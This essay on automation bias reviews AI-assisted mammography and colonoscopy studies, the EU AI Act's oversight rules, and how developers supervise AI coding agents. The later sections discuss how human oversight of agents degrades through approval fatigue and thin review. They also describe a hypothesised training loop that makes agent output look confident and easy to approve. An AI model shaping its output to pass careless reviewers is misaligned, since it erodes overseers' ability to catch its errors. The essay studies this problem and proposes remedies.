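*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of the trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also did 44% less reading with AI. If every mammogram in the group without AI had two readers, and each one in the AI group had one or two, then about 12% of those in the AI group had a second reader. In an interim analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

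Radiologists using AI could find more cancers at screening and still miss more of the dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result narrowly met that standard. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

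Gommers and colleagues also reported higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers find, which signal detection theory calls the hit rate. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial measured sensitivity as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

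This formula counts every extra cancer found as a gain, even one that would never have made the woman ill. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden at least until a later screening. Finding them early may save lives or lead to needless treatment.

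An expert panel took a hopeful view of the extra cancers in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to harm the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The MASAI trial tested the marks and the sorting together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. Sorting changes how often a radiologist sees a cancer. In a separate study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87% of cancers found at screening a score of 10. If that held in the trial, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 20 of the mammograms that scored 10 and in about one in 1,000 of the others. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the sorting may have made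 radiologists more ready to find cancer in the first group and more likely to overlook it in the second.

### When the AI is wrong

The trial's averages include mammograms on which the AI was wrong, but do not show how well radiologists read those mammograms. The danger in such cases is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation, or treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear, when other available evidence contradicts it.

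In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each and assign every one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

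| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are less simple than they look, because the radiologists never read without suggestions. The gap between the columns includes the help they got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. A rough model can separate the two. Suppose a radiologist follows the suggestion on a share *f* of mammograms and judges the rest alone, with accuracy *a*. Then

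correct when the suggestion is right = f + (1 − f)a

correct when the suggestion is wrong = (1 − f)a

The gap between the columns is therefore *f*. The inexperienced radiologists would have followed the suggestion about 60% of the time and been right about 49% of the time when they judged alone. For the very experienced, the figures are 37% and 72%.

According to this model, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of the mammograms in the main test with suggestions, compared with 49% alone, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists would have gained nothing. The model assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were of ordinary difficulty, which may not be true, but it shows that following a fallible adviser can be reasonable for someone who is less reliable than the adviser.

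*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a real AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, half of them with at least 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something suspicious.

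On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. This is better evidence of harm than the 2023 experiment because it includes unaided reading. However, everyone read without AI first, and the AI made far more mistakes on these cases than it would in a clinic. The true effect could be larger, because readers who see the AI fail so often might learn to distrust it, or smaller, because readers might be less careful in a test than with a patient.

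Even among healthy women for whom the AI raised false alarms, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it put three false marks on the images.

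One explanation is that readers can dismiss a false mark after looking at that spot, but when the AI marks nothing, they would have to search the whole image again to check for a missed cancer. Another is that readers with AI needed stronger evidence before calling a woman back, so they called back fewer women both with and without cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found the same combination in another experiment with many cancers. With AI, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and readers took 38% less time.

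Experiments have produced mixed results. Hall (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, they looked longer at areas containing lesions and rated suspicious cases slightly more accurately overall, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change.

Experience may protect people more in some tasks than in others. Dratsch and his colleagues concluded that radiologists at any level of expertise can be subject to automation bias, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. But *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found no such effect among very experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked one, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable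 in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the result covers only false marks, not cases where the AI fails to mark an aneurysm.

### How automation bias differs from inattention

Automation bias differs from the inattention of the Uber test car's operator, who didn't look at the evidence. A person with automation bias may look at the evidence and still give the machine's answer too much weight, as the nursing students did with misleading predictions.

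The eye-tracking results suggest that the British readers' main problem was judgement. On the cancers the AI missed, their eyes stopped on 0.47 points per second without AI and 0.44 with it, a drop of 6%, while their sensitivity fell by almost half. This crude measure does not show whether a reader's eyes reached the cancer, so some readers may have searched less thoroughly while moving their eyes just as often.

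This distinction affects which preventive measures work. A camera that can detect a driver looking at her phone can't detect that a radiologist has looked at a shadow and dismissed it because the AI didn't mark it. Rest breaks may not help the radiologist much either. Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the AI's threshold to account for the harm from missed cancers, but a lower threshold produces more marks. In their study, readers took 34 seconds over cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, according to AuntMinnie.

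Automation bias also resembles a general tendency to follow advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A second radiologist could therefore mislead the first by giving her opinion too early. If the two read the scan separately, each can catch what the other misses.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

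Doctors who rely on AI might also become worse at working without it. Bainbridge described this loss of skill, which later researchers call deskilling. Colonoscopy is a good setting for testing it. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

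During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They wanted to know what happened when doctors worked without the AI.

Four Polish clinics had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether doctors used it. The researchers examined records from about three months before and three months after AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

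| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the study did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed over the winter could have caused it.

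The most obvious change was in the clinics' workload, which rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the records didn't capture. Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they mainly look for growths.

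The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload would easily explain this, because it would affect examinations both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, if doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that earlier trials made AI look more helpful than it was. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the doctors in those trials may have done unusually badly in the examinations without AI. This is worth testing, but the Polish figures alone give it little support. The difference between examinations with and without AI was only 2.9 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

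Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. The more skilled doctors may have had more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months is also likely to fall afterwards because luck contributed to it. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, though there were too few to reveal a small change.

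It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They still worked without AI on many days, and they had been practising medicine for almost 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues argued that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, to rule out a general effect of time. This is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill because of AI. The researchers also suggested that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. That is more plausible over such a short period, and people can recover from a change of habit faster than from a lost skill.

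van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title, proposed a more favourable explanation. Doctors might practise spotting growths less and put the effort into inspecting the whole bowel surface or deciding what a growth is. They called this "skill reallocation" and wrote that the Polish study showed it was already happening. But the study measured only a fall in detection, not any improvement elsewhere. In a reply, three of the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

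### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
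|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were then 7% lower than before AI (confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher). The adjusted fall in Poland was 31%, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

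Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had largely ignored its marks, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

The results for beginners are harder to interpret. On average, the inexperienced doctors' examinations in the last period came about 17 months after those in the first. The doctors would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations after the AI was removed. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in detection without AI, but its doctors may also have improved over time.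 *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

The measured evidence for deskilling therefore comes mainly from one observational study, which nobody has yet clearly confirmed. A trial could settle much of the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then having them all work without it for a while, with a similar mix of patients.

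### Why the results are compatible

The Swedish trial measured radiologists' average performance with AI. The experiments with wrong suggestions measured their performance when the AI was wrong, and the Polish study measured doctors' performance without it. AI can improve doctors' average performance while making them do worse when it is wrong and when they work without it.

Suppose 1,000 women with breast cancer attend screening, and the AI marks the cancer in 850 of them. The numbers below are invented, but the totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI and the second row is close to the result of the eye-tracking experiment.

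| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 that the AI marks | 635 | 745 | +110 |
| 150 that the AI misses | 105 | 60 | −45 |
| All 1,000 | 740 | 805 | +65 |

The programme finds 65 more cancers, although its readers are much worse at finding the cancers the AI misses. It helps women in general but harms those whose cancers are among the 45, and neither they nor their doctors are likely to find out.

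Now suppose that readers who are used to AI find a fifth fewer cancers when it is off, about as large a fall as in Poland. They would then find 592 of the 1,000 without AI, 148 fewer than before. The programme would still find more cancers overall as long as the AI was off for less than

65 / (65 + 148) ≈ 31%

of the women. A hospital whose AI is rarely off could accept a considerable loss of unaided skill, whereas a doctor who also works at a clinic without AI might do more harm there than she prevents at the hospital.

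The MASAI researchers could measure the second row directly. They could run the software on the mammograms of women in the group without AI, pick out the cancers it scores low, and compare how many such cancers radiologists found in each group. That would show how much harm automation bias does in real screening, where the AI makes fewer mistakes and the results affect patients.

AI's average benefit also depends on the task. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some of them with help from the language model GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76% on average, and those who didn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that doctors benefit more when they can check the AI's output easily, as they can with a mark on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the mammography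 results only in part, since a missing mark isn't easy to check either.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

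These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Sánchez reports that the obligations for high-risk AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use AI, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, had criticised this approach in 2022. He argued that people often cannot provide the oversight that rules for government algorithms require of them. Such rules can then make a faulty system look safe and leave the overseer to take the blame when it fails. Bainbridge had made a similar objection about plant operators.

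The awareness that Article 14 calls for may not be enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received advice from a language model containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. The training did not make them immune to the errors. It may still have reduced the harm, but the trial could not test this because it included no untrained doctors.

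Five radiology societies also warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that automation bias can weaken scan readers' ability to oversee AI. Sánchez adds that a doctor can meet a "human in the loop" requirement by signing off on a recommendation without examining it.

Green's criticism is strongest where the law relies on the overseer to catch errors that she has no good way to recognise. It applies less to Article 14's demands on developers, who can make errors easier to catch, for example by having the reader record her opinion before seeing the AI's marks. It also does not show that AI with weak human oversight is worse than no AI. In MASAI, radiologists and the software together got good results, even if the radiologists were poor at catching what the software missed.

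Regulators would need a way to tell whether oversight works. Sánchez proposes studying how often doctors override the AI, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either that they accept everything or that the AI is nearly always right. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Hospitals could also borrow from airport baggage screening and occasionally add to readers' usual cases an old mammogram with a known cancer that the AI missed. This would show how often readers catch such cancers, but hospitals would have to use enough of these mammograms to get a reliable answer without teaching readers to expect them.

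## Developers who supervise AI coding agents

A radiologist can examine a scan without the AI's marks, but a software developer who uses an AI coding agent has to judge work the agent produced, and it may produce more than she has time to read.

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it work on a computer. Suppose a developer tells it to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it. The agent searches the project's files for the code that handles orders, plans a change and edits the files. It then runs the program's tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program behaves as expected. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it reports that it has finished.

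The developer still states the task, approves actions before the agent takes them, answers its questions and reviews the finished code. In a company, a colleague often reviews the code too. The developer submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can comment on before someone merges it into the shared program.

These jobs can fill much of a working week. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its AI coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

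### Approving actions

Claude Code users have to approve each action by hand by default, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the approval prompts.

That figure alone cannot show that developers are rubber-stamping prompts, just as a low override rate cannot show it for doctors who use AI. Suppose one action in 1,000 would do serious damage. A supervisor who rejected only the harmful actions would approve 99.9% of prompts, while one who rejected 7% of prompts at random would approve 93% of them, including 93% of the harmful actions. To measure how well people supervise, a researcher would need to know which actions they should have rejected.

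People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, a share that rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study.

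Anthropic says experienced users interrupt agents more often because they stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed, according to CFA UK's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the extra interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching closely. Users who have turned approval off can no longer stop the agent by rejecting an action, so they have to interrupt it instead.

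Growing trust may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic notes that some users may be switching from the default to the setting they prefer. People who disliked working with the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

### Code that looks fine

Finished code offers a better test of supervision, because researchers can plant mistakes in it and count how many of them people find. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some had known they weren't checking properly, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards. One began checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several had been busy sending prompts and approving commands,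 but had checked only whether the result seemed to work.

The researchers then had 36 people who knew the programming language Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's first version was correct, in two it had a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, which those tests did not catch. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

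Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most of them had made some effort to check. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
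|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people checked the code but didn't check anything specific to the task. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example in the instructions might not. To find the defect, the participant had to consider that refunds could go wrong.

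Unlike Mackworth's watchers, participants improved over time. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they recognised defects more often. Feedback may have helped, although practice could also explain some of the improvement. Developers at work, like radar operators on a real watch, rarely get such feedback.

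A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so a larger study needs to confirm the difference.

Programming skill had a clearer effect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so there was no sign that people learn to supervise an agent just by using one often.

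These results could overstate or understate how well developers do at work. Two-thirds of the tasks began with a defect, and people tend to find fewer targets when targets are rare. But one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had been important.

### Twice as many pull requests

The volunteers in that experiment could keep checking until they were satisfied, but reviewers in a company have a queue of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to that queue at a mid-sized software company, using records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

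The company reached its goal. The average active developer made about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused much of the increase, but perhaps not all, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by about half.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each person therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company gave much of the work to automated reviewers.

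| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, the first row implies that the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold. But people did not write fewer reviews than before. The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment doubled. The amount of detailed human reviewing stayed much the same for each person and covered a shrinking share of the code. (An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment.)

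He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. This share is weak evidence of quality because it measures how often changes pass review, which can stay the same if the code and the reviewing both get worse.

Reverts are better evidence, because they happen after review. Reverting a change means undoing it, usually because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden surge in obviously broken code. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A mistake like the ignored refunds could stay in the program for months without adding to the count. And when the total number of pull requests triples, a flat share still means three times as many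 reverts.

The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI use had multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. However, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

The flat rates also fit two more favourable explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may rarely have caught any. The company could test these explanations by having skilled developers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes no person had reviewed and count the defects.

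Other evidence is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs typically differed by 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

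By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than pull requests written by people. That could mean closer scrutiny, but a count of comments is informative only if it excludes those written by bots. Bots wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

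### Facts missing from the task

Reviewing is harder when the agent lacked a fact it needed. The developer who requested order cancellations may not have said what should happen if the parcel has already left the warehouse. To fill this parametrisation gap, the agent can search the project for the answer, ask her or guess. If it guesses wrongly, its code may still pass every test, because the code is right for the situation the agent assumed. Dekker and Woods's term "literal-minded" describes both such an agent and the software on the 737 MAX.

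In early experiments, agents mostly guessed when a request left out details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and removed much of the detail. The models did not ask for it unless their instructions told them to. When they were required to ask, answers from a simulated user improved results by up to 74%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, then performed 89% as well as it did with the full reports.

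An agent required to ask a question on every task may ask about the wrong thing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could recognise on their own when they needed help. Each of the 300 tasks contained three to five obstacles, such as a missing fact or contradictory instructions. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person for help at any time.

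Given all the information, four leading models solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 1% to 9%. They asked about only 24% to 36% of the obstacles.

The fall in tasks solved looks worse than the agents' judgement really was, because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to pass. If it has a 35% chance of asking about each of four obstacles, independently, its chance of asking about all four is

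0.35⁴ ≈ 1.5%

An agent would need to notice each obstacle 84% of the time to have an even chance of passing. Still, an agent that overlooks about two-thirds of the obstacles leaves many for the developer to catch.

The agent could ask about everything, but the developer would then spend her day answering, and might answer as carelessly as people approve prompts. So Trinh and colleagues also scored how well agents chose their questions. Precision, *P*, is the share of questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall, *R*, is the share of obstacles the agent asks about. The score is

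2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five obstacles has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. No model scored above 58% on either kind of task.

Many gaps in the instructions appear only once work has begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written instructions. A developer who writes the instructions before seeing the database details may overlook the same gaps, so telling her to be more precise at the start would not fully solve the problem.

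Setting aside time for the agent to ask questions seems to help a good deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. They instructed the agent to ask a simulated client about missing details before writing any code. They compared three conditions for two of the models.

| Model | Solved without questions | Solved after questions | Solved with all requirements |
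|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap for both models in the table. The strongest of the nine models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking questions. But even with all the requirements, the two models in the table each failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so missing requirements explain only some of the failures.

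The simulated client was also unusually helpful, because it had the complete requirements and a second program checked its answers. A real client may not know what she wants until she sees the software. Of the requirements that emerged after the first request in the original freelance conversations, about 31% came up when the conversation was more than a quarter over. An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning could miss some of these. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete coding tasks, separates whether the user can answer a question from whether the answer would help.

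In everyday use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, according to an Anthropic finding cited in AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. The older result that models ask only when told to may therefore be out of date. But the number of questions does not show whether Claude Code asked about the facts that mattered, and the agents in HiL-Bench were bad at that.

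### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the user has to judge a long, fast stream of plans, commands and results while trying to get her own work done. After approving many prompts she stops reading them closely, which Mitchell et al. call approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the skill and the knowledge of the project that she needs to judge it. This leaves her least prepared for the rare cases when she is most needed, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

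Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Companies train AI models partly on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and a company treats approval as a sign of good work, training can make agents' output sound more confident and easier to skim. This makes careless approval more likely, which worsens the data for the next round of training. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed this loop.

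The case that supervising agents causes approval fatigue and loss of skill is plausible but incomplete. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write or study, not people who supervise agents, and some of it is self-reported. Research on deskilling in colonoscopy has produced conflicting results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents found as many silent defects as people who rarely delegated, but the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. Nobody seems to have followed developers for a year or two and tested how well they review code without help.

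Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for those that use them.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question about her reasons |
| Decision design | The agent needs approval only for certain actions, or presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks how long reviews take, or plants known errors to see whether the user catches them |
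| Training and exercises | Developers regularly do some work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving, and has no target for the number of approvals |

Researchers have tested several of these ideas, but mostly in other jobs. Rest breaks helped Mackworth's watchers, and periods of manual work helped people monitor automation. Airports already plant known threats for screeners to find, and the blood bank study gives some support to having the user commit to an answer first.

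Other ideas have less evidence behind them. Mitchell and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring that they describe as new, but report no tests of either. One would track whether a reviewer stops requesting extra information as the stakes rise, and the other would track whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge employees' performance. Their position paper includes no experiment, so it cannot show how well the remedies would work together for developers.

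### The case for checking less

A developer who lets most actions through may be using her time well. This is the argument that Moray and Inagaki made about complacency, and it is easy to apply to a single approval. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm, a check has a probability *d* of catching that harm, the harm would cost *L* and the check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile if

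p × d × L > c

Say that one action in 10,000 is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful ones and each check takes ten seconds. Checking then pays only if the harm would cost more than

10 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = 200,000 seconds

or about 56 hours of work. A bad edit to a file that the developer can restore in a minute falls far below that. Deleting the only copy of a customer database is well above it. Approving every action by hand would waste effort on the first, and might leave her too tired to stop the second.

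The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that people already think roughly this way. They checked more when the work was important and less when they were in a hurry or the agent had been doing well. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that constant vigilance would defeat the purpose of delegating, but they object that people are poor at recognising when they have checked too little. The confidence ratings support this objection. The rule above requires an estimate of *p*, and a developer who feels almost equally sure of good and bad code will estimate it badly.

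Automated rules can take over some of these decisions. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer where it cannot reach anything valuable, and require approval only for actions outside it. Tests and security scanners can check properties that need no human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such limits and checks, so they partly agree with people who favour better tools. But they argue that tools alone cannot deal with long hours, lost skill or a reviewer who doesn't understand the code.

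They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise. The difference is real but doesn't show that people cannot adapt. The volunteers who found more defects after seeing their results seem to have adapted within a single session. Giving developers similar feedback at work is the harder problem.

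### When a second machine does the watching

Companies already delegate some supervision to other machines, such as the automated reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues also mention "guardian agents", which could monitor both the agent and its user for signs that supervision is failing.

An automated reviewer does not get bored and can read every line, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent leaves a defect in 10 of every 100 changes, and the reviewer misses one defect in ten at random, one change in 100 gets through with a defect. Suppose instead that half of the defects come from information that neither program has, such as what the client wants to happen to a parcel that has already left. The reviewer misses all five of those and, on average, half a defect among the other five, so about five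 and a half get through. A better model might let fewer defects through, but it could not find a requirement that nobody had written down or given to it.

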